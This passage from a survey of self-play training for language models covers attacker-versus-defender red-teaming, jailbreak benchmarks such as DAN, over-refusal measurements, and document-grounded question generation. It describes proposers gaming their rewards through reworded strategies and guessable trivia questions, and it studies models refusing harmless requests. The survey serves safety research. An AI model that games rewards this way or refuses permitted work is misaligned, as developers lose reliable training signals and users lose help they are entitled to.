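| Solver also trains | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
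| Solver stays fixed | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Solver also trains, proposer learns at half the rate | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

Training the solver seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it. But Tava ran each version only once, and the first two versions already differed clearly after two updates, before the first solver update could have had any effect, so chance may explain some of the gap at 12 updates. The slower proposer kept more variety but was less successful, and at similar success rates its prompts were no more varied than those of the first version.

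The proposer's prompts narrowed toward the kinds that succeeded. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, the successful prompts were more similar to each other than the full set of prompts was. New prompts that resembled earlier successes also succeeded 10 to 14 percentage points more often than other new prompts. Rewarding only success therefore kept pushing the proposer toward a smaller range of prompts, even when the solver never changed.

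Little of this showed up in word-based measures. Late in training, 83% to 88% of the jointly trained proposer's prompts began with the same four words, but the average overlap in three-word sequences between prompts for the same request hardly changed because the rest of the wording still varied.

The results may differ because Tava's solver learned less. It received only about 12 small training steps per round, and more than half of the proposer's training prompts still succeeded near the end, so training put little pressure on the proposer to move away from its most common pattern. In Self-RedTeam, the proposer succeeded less often as the solver improved. The systems also differ in seeds, rewards and use of hidden reasoning, and neither study separates the effects of these factors.

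### Keeping strategies varied

Making the proposer's word choices more random does not reliably make its prompts more varied. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained separate proposers and solvers with GRPO, and the proposers settled on a few ways of framing a request. An adaptive entropy bonus slightly increased variety but was hard to tune. Another technique kept the randomness of individual words stable but did not change the dominant strategy. The researchers recommend rewarding new strategies instead, or giving the proposer several different sets of instructions.

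*PIPETTE* (2026) reports that proposers can satisfy diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies while their coverage of unfamiliar strategies stops growing. A reward for new strategies therefore needs a way to recognize the same strategy in different words, as R-Diverse does for mathematics problems.

Zong and colleagues describe several other approaches. One makes known attacks stop working, so the proposer has to find new types. Another trains the solver against a varied population of proposers instead of one. A third replays earlier failures to the solver so it doesn't forget them, much as R-Diverse replays old problems.

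### Whether joint training produces safer models

Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with training the solver on a fixed set of prompts. The table gives their results for a 14-billion-parameter model. Both trained versions also learned from 30,000 examples of ordinary responses. The first four rows give the share of harmful requests that led to harmful responses.

| Test | Original model | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
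|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play made models safer than fixed prompts did on three of the four tests of harmful requests. Its largest advantage was on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds for training. It did no better than fixed prompts on DAN, a set of prompts meant to get a model to ignore its restrictions. The evidence for self-play is therefore strongest for requests that resemble the training data.

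Bullwinkel and colleagues also had mixed results on DAN. Their best solver, based on a 7-billion-parameter model, reduced harmful responses from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN. They suggest that the narrow range of training prompts may explain the weaker result. They did not test this by training a second solver on more varied prompts, and the DAN prompts may be harder.

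### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can score well on harmful requests by refusing too much. In the table above, self-play left the share of harmless requests answered nearly unchanged on XSTest and lowered it by 2.3 points on WildJailbreak. The drop was larger for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which answered 98.4% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests before training and 93.6% afterward. A self-play version of the same model without hidden reasoning answered only 52.8%.

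Published results also conflict on whether Self-RedTeam raises or lowers XSTest compliance. Liu and colleagues report that it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's compliance from 94.8% to 96.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues, using figures from another group's paper, list a drop from 95.6% to 82.8% for the same base model. Different training runs or scoring methods could explain the discrepancy.

Even within one study, the measured change in refusals depends on which harmless prompts are used. The solver that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained against their stronger proposer answered 93.6% of harmless XSTest requests, close to the original model's 95.6%, but on WildJailbreak it answered 88.8%, down from 99.2%. In Tava's first study, refusals rose by at most two out of 56 harmless prompts, but those were ordinary instructions, which are a weaker test of excessive caution than harmless requests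 that look harmful. Joint training therefore doesn't have to make a model much more likely to refuse, but testing a few ordinary prompts isn't enough to rule out such an increase.

### Ordinary conduct

Safety training can also affect how a model handles requests unrelated to harm. Liu and colleagues measured this with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions that compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4o. The 14-billion-parameter model's win rate was 36.9% before self-play, 21.0% after self-play without the additional examples of ordinary responses, and 38.1% after self-play with them.

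The drop may have more to do with training the model to reason in a new format than with the range of prompts, since the version without hidden reasoning kept a win rate of 37.7% with no additional examples. A gap in the prompts could also have contributed, because the game rewards safety and appropriate refusals but not the quality of conversation. The prompts for the additional examples came from two existing collections and the model wrote only the responses, so the examples didn't rely on it to write varied requests.

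Perez and colleagues searched for a wider range of faults by changing the proposer's instructions. They found that the chatbot gave out real phone numbers as its own, repeated private text from its training data, and discussed some groups of people more offensively than others. When the proposer and chatbot held longer conversations, one offensive reply made further offensive replies more likely. A search limited to offensive replies to single questions would have missed most of these faults. Developers can detect some of them, such as the bias between groups, only by comparing many responses.

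Developers may also want a model to be honest about its uncertainty, to disagree with a mistaken user, or to respect a user's choices. Rewards designed for refusals do little to teach these behaviors. Self-RedTeam's classifier gives only three yes-or-no labels, so a flattering or evasive answer to a harmless question can get the same reward as an honest one.

Developers could borrow the grid from Rainbow Teaming to produce varied scenarios that test these traits. For honesty, one axis could list subjects, such as medicine or the user's own writing. The other could list reasons an honest answer is difficult, such as missing evidence or a user who hopes for praise. Each cell would also need contrasting cases, much as Self-RedTeam uses harmless seeds to balance harmful ones. For example, a model that practiced only on weak essays might learn to criticize good essays too.

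## Material and checks from outside the model

Even when designers supply a grid of subjects and situations, a proposer fills it with what it learned in earlier training. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPICE* that this is why self-play stalls. They say the proposer struggles to challenge the solver because both know the same things, and errors in the proposer's questions and answers grow as both roles train on them. In their view, a closed loop can only rearrange what the model already knows, so lasting improvement requires material from outside.

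A standard result in information theory supports part of this argument. Let W be some set of facts about the world, θ the model's parameters and X the text that the model generates. If nothing outside the model influences X, then

I(W; X) ≤ I(W; θ)

Here, I denotes mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The generated text therefore can't reveal more about W than the parameters do. Random sampling makes the text less predictable, but the randomness is unrelated to W. A model that has never seen a hospital's new dosing rules can write thousands of prompts about dosing, but it won't learn those rules by training on them.

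The inequality doesn't account for how much computation it takes to make information usable. The rules of Go fit on a page and in principle determine the best move in every position, but AlphaZero still needed a great deal of self-play to learn to play well. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They accept that a closed loop creates no new information in Claude Shannon's sense, which concerns only how unpredictable data is. But they argue that computation can turn existing information into structure that a limited model can learn. For example, a proposer can easily multiply two large primes and ask the solver to recover them from the product, which is much harder.

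### Measuring what a model can learn

Their measure, epiplexity, comes from *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). It is the amount of structure in a set of data that an observer with limited computing power can learn. Consider every predictive model P that fits within a set size and computing budget, and choose the one that minimizes

length of P + average of log₂[1 ÷ P(data)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the second is the number needed to record whatever the model fails to predict. Epiplexity is the first term for the best P. A sentence repeated a thousand times has low epiplexity because a very short model predicts it. Random digits also have low epiplexity because no model predicts them better than guessing, so the best model is short. A varied set of algebra problems scores higher because predicting it well requires a model that contains the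 rules of algebra.

Nobody can find the shortest such model for real prompts, so Liu, Qi and colleagues estimate its length by training a language model on the data:

epiplexity ≈ Σ (loss on a token when first seen − loss on it after training)

If a token takes 3 bits to encode at first and 1 bit after training, it adds 2 bits to the total. A random digit takes about 3.3 bits both times, so it adds nothing unless the model memorizes it. The researchers train for up to 20 passes over the data and use the pass that best balances the two terms.

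Epiplexity depends on the solver used to measure it as well as on the data. When Liu, Qi and colleagues measured the same generated tasks with increasingly large solvers, epiplexity first rose and then fell. They suggest that the larger solvers memorized the tasks instead of learning their structure. A fall in epiplexity during training could therefore reflect a change in the solver rather than worse prompts.

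### Rewards and epiplexity over nine rounds

Liu, Qi and colleagues then ran Absolute Zero for nine rounds with a 3-billion-parameter model and estimated the epiplexity of each round's tasks. The table gives these estimates in thousands of bits.

| Solver's task | Solver's reward, rounds 1 and 9 | Proposer's reward, rounds 1 and 9 | Epiplexity across the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the input | 0.15, 0.94 | −0.15, −0.46 | 49–50 in five rounds, 163–183 in four |
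| Predict the output | −0.04, 0.32 | −0.07, 0.04 | 45 in two rounds, 146–160 in seven |
| Write the program | −0.30, −0.15 | −0.78, −0.33 | 76–77 in five rounds, 459–474 in four |

The solver's reward rose on all three kinds of task, while epiplexity fluctuated. The proposer's reward fell on input tasks as the solver mastered them. Liu, Qi and colleagues conclude that rewards can rise even when the loop has stopped producing more to learn.

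The pattern of the jumps weakens this conclusion. Each kind of task has two levels of epiplexity with nothing in between, and the values within the lower level hardly change. Changes in the prompts would probably have produced intermediate values. The estimate may instead have jumped because the best balance fell on a different training pass in different rounds. The experiment therefore supports monitoring more than the reward, but it is weak evidence that the loop ran out of learnable material. Liu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity is not yet widely validated and that learnable structure is not always useful for the task.

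### Questions drawn from documents

A more direct test is to compare self-play with and without outside material. In SPICE, a program picks a passage at random from 20,000 web documents and adds it to the proposer's prompt. The proposer writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. The question is either multiple-choice with four options or has a short answer, such as a number. The solver then makes eight attempts at the question. One model plays both roles, but only the proposer sees the passage.

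The proposer's reward depends on learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate:

reward = exp(−[p(1 − p) − 0.25]² ÷ 0.02)

The proposer's reward is 1 when half the attempts succeed, 0.82 when a quarter do and 0.04 when none do. The reward includes no penalty for repetition. Randomly chosen passages determine the subjects, and the system keeps at most one question per passage for training, so the proposer can't increase its reward by returning to the same subject.

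A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 43.9% accuracy on mathematics and general reasoning with documents and 40.7% without them. In the main comparison, which used four base models, SPICE beat R-Zero by 2.4 to 5.4 points and Absolute Zero by 2.2 to 4.2 points. These results measure accuracy, not the variety of the questions, so some of the benefit may come from more reliable answers.

The proposer's reward also mattered. When Liu, Jin and colleagues kept the documents but replaced the proposer's reward with Absolute Zero's, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 48.2% on mathematics and from 35.0% to 30.8% on general reasoning.

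The choice of documents largely determined which skills improved. The table gives average accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40.3% | 27.9% |
| General reasoning only | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| Mathematics only | 53.4% | 29.8% |
| Both | 50.6% | 35.0% |

Mathematics documents raised general reasoning by only about two points. The paper reports the best overall average for the mixed collection, 44.9% compared with 43.2% for mathematics alone. But the separate averages for the seven mathematics benchmarks and the four others work out to 44.8% overall for mathematics alone. The mixture balanced the two areas better but gave almost no gain in the overall average.

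Learning from documents can also reward the wrong kind of difficulty. In an example from Liu, Jin and colleagues, an early question about a passage on the solar system asked for the Moon's diameter, while a later one about the same passage required the solver to work out a star's distance from the geometry of an eclipse. The later question exercises reasoning, but the proposer can also earn reward for questions that don't. If a multiple-choice question asks for an arbitrary detail that the solver can only guess, about two of eight guesses will be right, which earns the proposer a reward of 0.82. The proposer's instructions call for questions that a solver can answer without the passage, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it follows them.

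Liu, Qi and colleagues object that a fixed collection eventually becomes routine too. SPICE draws 128 passages at each of 640 steps, about 82,000 in total, so it uses each of its 20,000 documents about four times on average. They suggest having the proposer search for new documents based on the solver's failures, but they did not test this. Such a search would require the model to identify gaps in its own knowledge.

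### A few human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Few, which adds a small set of outside questions to R-Zero. The questions come from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions gathered from the web. One version of R-Few uses 1% of the collection (about 2,300 questions) and the other uses 5% (about 11,600). Before the proposer writes each new question, a program puts zero to five random examples in its prompt. With zero examples, the proposer works much as it does in R-Zero. R-Few also keeps R-Zero's reward, which combines uncertainty with a repetition penalty.

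The solver trains on both the human questions and the generated ones that are neither too easy nor too hard, with the same filter applied to each set. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
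| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| All of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model, trained with self-play and 5% of the human questions, did slightly better than a model trained on all the human questions. For the smaller model, training on the full collection still scored 3.6 points higher.

The smaller model's gain from 1% of the collection could be noise. When Liu, Jin and colleagues ran R-Zero on the same 4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 46.6 on these nine benchmarks, compared with 48.2 here. That 1.6-point difference between reruns is almost as large as the 1.7 points R-Few gained from 1% of the collection. The two reruns agree for the larger model, which makes its 3-point gain with 5% of the collection more convincing. But that gain does not measure the effect of the examples in the proposer's prompt alone, because Yu, Liang and colleagues report that the solver's new training schedule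 also contributed.

### Specifications from a set distribution

Examples influence the proposer but don't guarantee that it writes any particular kind of task. *Tool-R0*, the self-play system for training models to call software tools, instead gives the proposer a specification for every task. The specification sets the subject area, whether the user makes a single request or has a conversation, how many tools are available, and how many calls the correct answer contains. A program picks these values at random, using probabilities the developers choose. In the experiments, 32 subject areas, including insurance, travel and weather, were equally likely.

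The system generates 10,000 candidate tasks per round, so it requests about 310 in each area. Training can change what the proposer writes about insurance, but not how often the program requests an insurance task. Lower rewards therefore can't make an area disappear, although the tasks within it can still become repetitive.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 24.9% to 47.8% on average across five benchmarks. The best version trained on an existing collection of tool-use tasks reached 46.1%. The experiments do not compare the system with and without specifications. The researchers say they consistently saw repetitive tasks without specifications, but give no figures. Their ablations tested other parts of the system, such as separate parameters for the two roles, which added 17.4 points.

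The specifications also exclude some behavior. The correct answer always contains one or two calls, so no task requires three, and none requires the model to recognize that it should make no call. Another part of the reward favors tasks where the user's request contains every value the calls need, so the solver gets little practice at asking for a missing booking number. Developers could add such cases to the distribution, but they would also have to change the reward and the way the system checks answers.

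### A taxonomy built before the prompts

Writing specifications by hand is harder for a subject with thousands of topics. Simula, the system that Davidson and colleagues developed, has a model map the subject first and then generate examples to fill the map:

1. The model reads a description of the desired dataset and proposes the main ways in which examples could differ. For stories about cats, these might be the type of cat, the format and the audience.
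2. It expands each of these into a taxonomy, one level at a time. For every category, it suggests subcategories several times, and a separate request adds missing ones and merges or removes others.
3. A program selects compatible categories, such as a house cat, a poem and an audience of travelers. The model turns them into several possible prompts, and the program picks one.
4. The model writes the example, then checks it against the requirements and revises or rejects it.

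This makes gaps predictable. If the taxonomies allow 200 combinations, 100 prompts can cover at most half of them. With 800 prompts, each combination can have four, but prompts written separately for the same combination tend to be similar. Simula reduces this similarity by generating several prompts in one request.

Davidson and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate data for five subjects and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on it, with ten runs for each setting. The full system matched or beat the simpler versions on nearly every dataset and at nearly every size. Using the whole depth of the taxonomy alone did no better on law exam questions than using only the broad top-level categories, and on grade-school mathematics, results improved slightly more slowly as the dataset grew. Combining the deeper taxonomy with varied prompts for each category improved results on all the datasets.

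Even the simplest version used the top level of the taxonomy, so the experiment shows the benefit of a more detailed taxonomy but not the benefit of having one. The experiment also used a stronger model to write the data for a weaker one, whereas in self-play the model would have to create the taxonomy for its own training.

### A filter or a better reward

Outside help can also be a check. In the self-play experiments with small programs described earlier, Pu and colleagues separated two uses of a program interpreter: filtering faulty programs out of the training pool, and supplying the true output used to mark answers for the reward. Without the true output, the solver's reward is the share of its 16 answers that agree with one another, and the proposer's reward depends on the output the proposer claimed.

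The table gives the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model under all seven tested combinations of filter and rewards. Before training, its accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language.

| Filter | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
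| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, runs failed unless they used the filter. Without it, solvers rewarded for agreement settled on shared wrong answers within about 200 steps. Solvers rewarded for true outputs failed because the pool filled with programs whose output depended on details such as the order in which Python stored items, so the "true" output became unreliable.

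The artificial language can't produce such programs, and there the reward made the difference between holding steady and collapsing. The claim that no reward is enough without a filter therefore depends on the setting. The gains with the filter are also less certain in this language, because each test had only 150 problems.

When the filter was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, using true outputs in the proposer's reward made the Python run collapse faster. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's answers to converge on the same mistake.

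They then let a fixed share of the rejected programs through, with both rewards based on the model's own answers. With 5% admitted, agreement among the solver's training answers began to diverge from their accuracy, but test accuracy hardly changed, at 66.8% compared with 67.4%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% with 20% admitted, but fell to 0.4% with 40%. Even then, an average over a wider set of tests was slightly above its starting value (32.9% compared with 31.3%), so a developer watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

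Admitting some invalid programs later in training did not help either. One run used the strict filter for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of the rejected programs. By step 500 its accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a run that kept the strict filter. The run that admitted 5% from the beginning lost much less accuracy, so the effect of admitting a small share of rejected programs may vary considerably between runs.

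These results are also relevant to the closed-loop argument. In one of the successful Python runs, neither role's reward used the true outputs. The interpreter only determined which programs entered the pool, yet accuracy rose from 14% to 67%. Much of the necessary ability must already have been in the model, although some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format.

Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks passed the filter and entered the pool, mainly because few were of suitable difficulty for the solver. Pu and colleagues recommend adding outside tasks from time to time instead of loosening the filter.

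### Gaps in the sources and filters

Outside material has gaps that depend on who produced it. Web documents contain few examples of a person asking for a missing fact, and a question whose answer must appear in the document never requires the model to ask for one. A small sample from a collection of human questions can also miss rare kinds of task. If a kind makes up one in 10,000 questions, a random sample of 2,300 has about a 79% chance of missing it. Keeping original data in the training set helps prevent model collapse, but it protects only the kinds of task that this data contains.

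A taxonomy can have the same gaps as the model that writes it. Simula's taxonomies included 99% of the chemical elements that experts list, but only 46% of the categories in an expert classification of animals. Some gaps come from the procedure rather than missing knowledge. On three topics that are more subjective, such as types of online harm, a single request produced half of the experts' categories, while Simula's repeated suggestions and revisions produced 78%. The model also proposed many valid categories that the experts had left out, though a model from the same family judged their validity. Such a taxonomy is safest to use alongside an expert list, because each can fill gaps in the other.

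Filters also create gaps. Pu and colleagues' strict filter excludes every program whose output varies between runs, so a solver trained on the rest gets no practice with programs that simulate dice rolls or report the current time. The filter keeps training stable, but it reduces coverage for a model that should help with ordinary programming.

Model-based filters can remove valid but less familiar material. Davidson and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 378 elementary mathematics questions in several languages and then check its own answers. It rejected 14 answers in English, 29 in Korean and 41 in Nepali. About three-quarters of the rejected Nepali answers were correct. On competition mathematics, the filter also rejected a larger share of answers to harder problems. A filter like this could leave a training set with fewer difficult tasks and fewer tasks in less common languages, even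 if the proposer wrote equal numbers for each difficulty level and language. Developers can detect this by comparing rejection rates across categories and having people check samples of what the filter removed.
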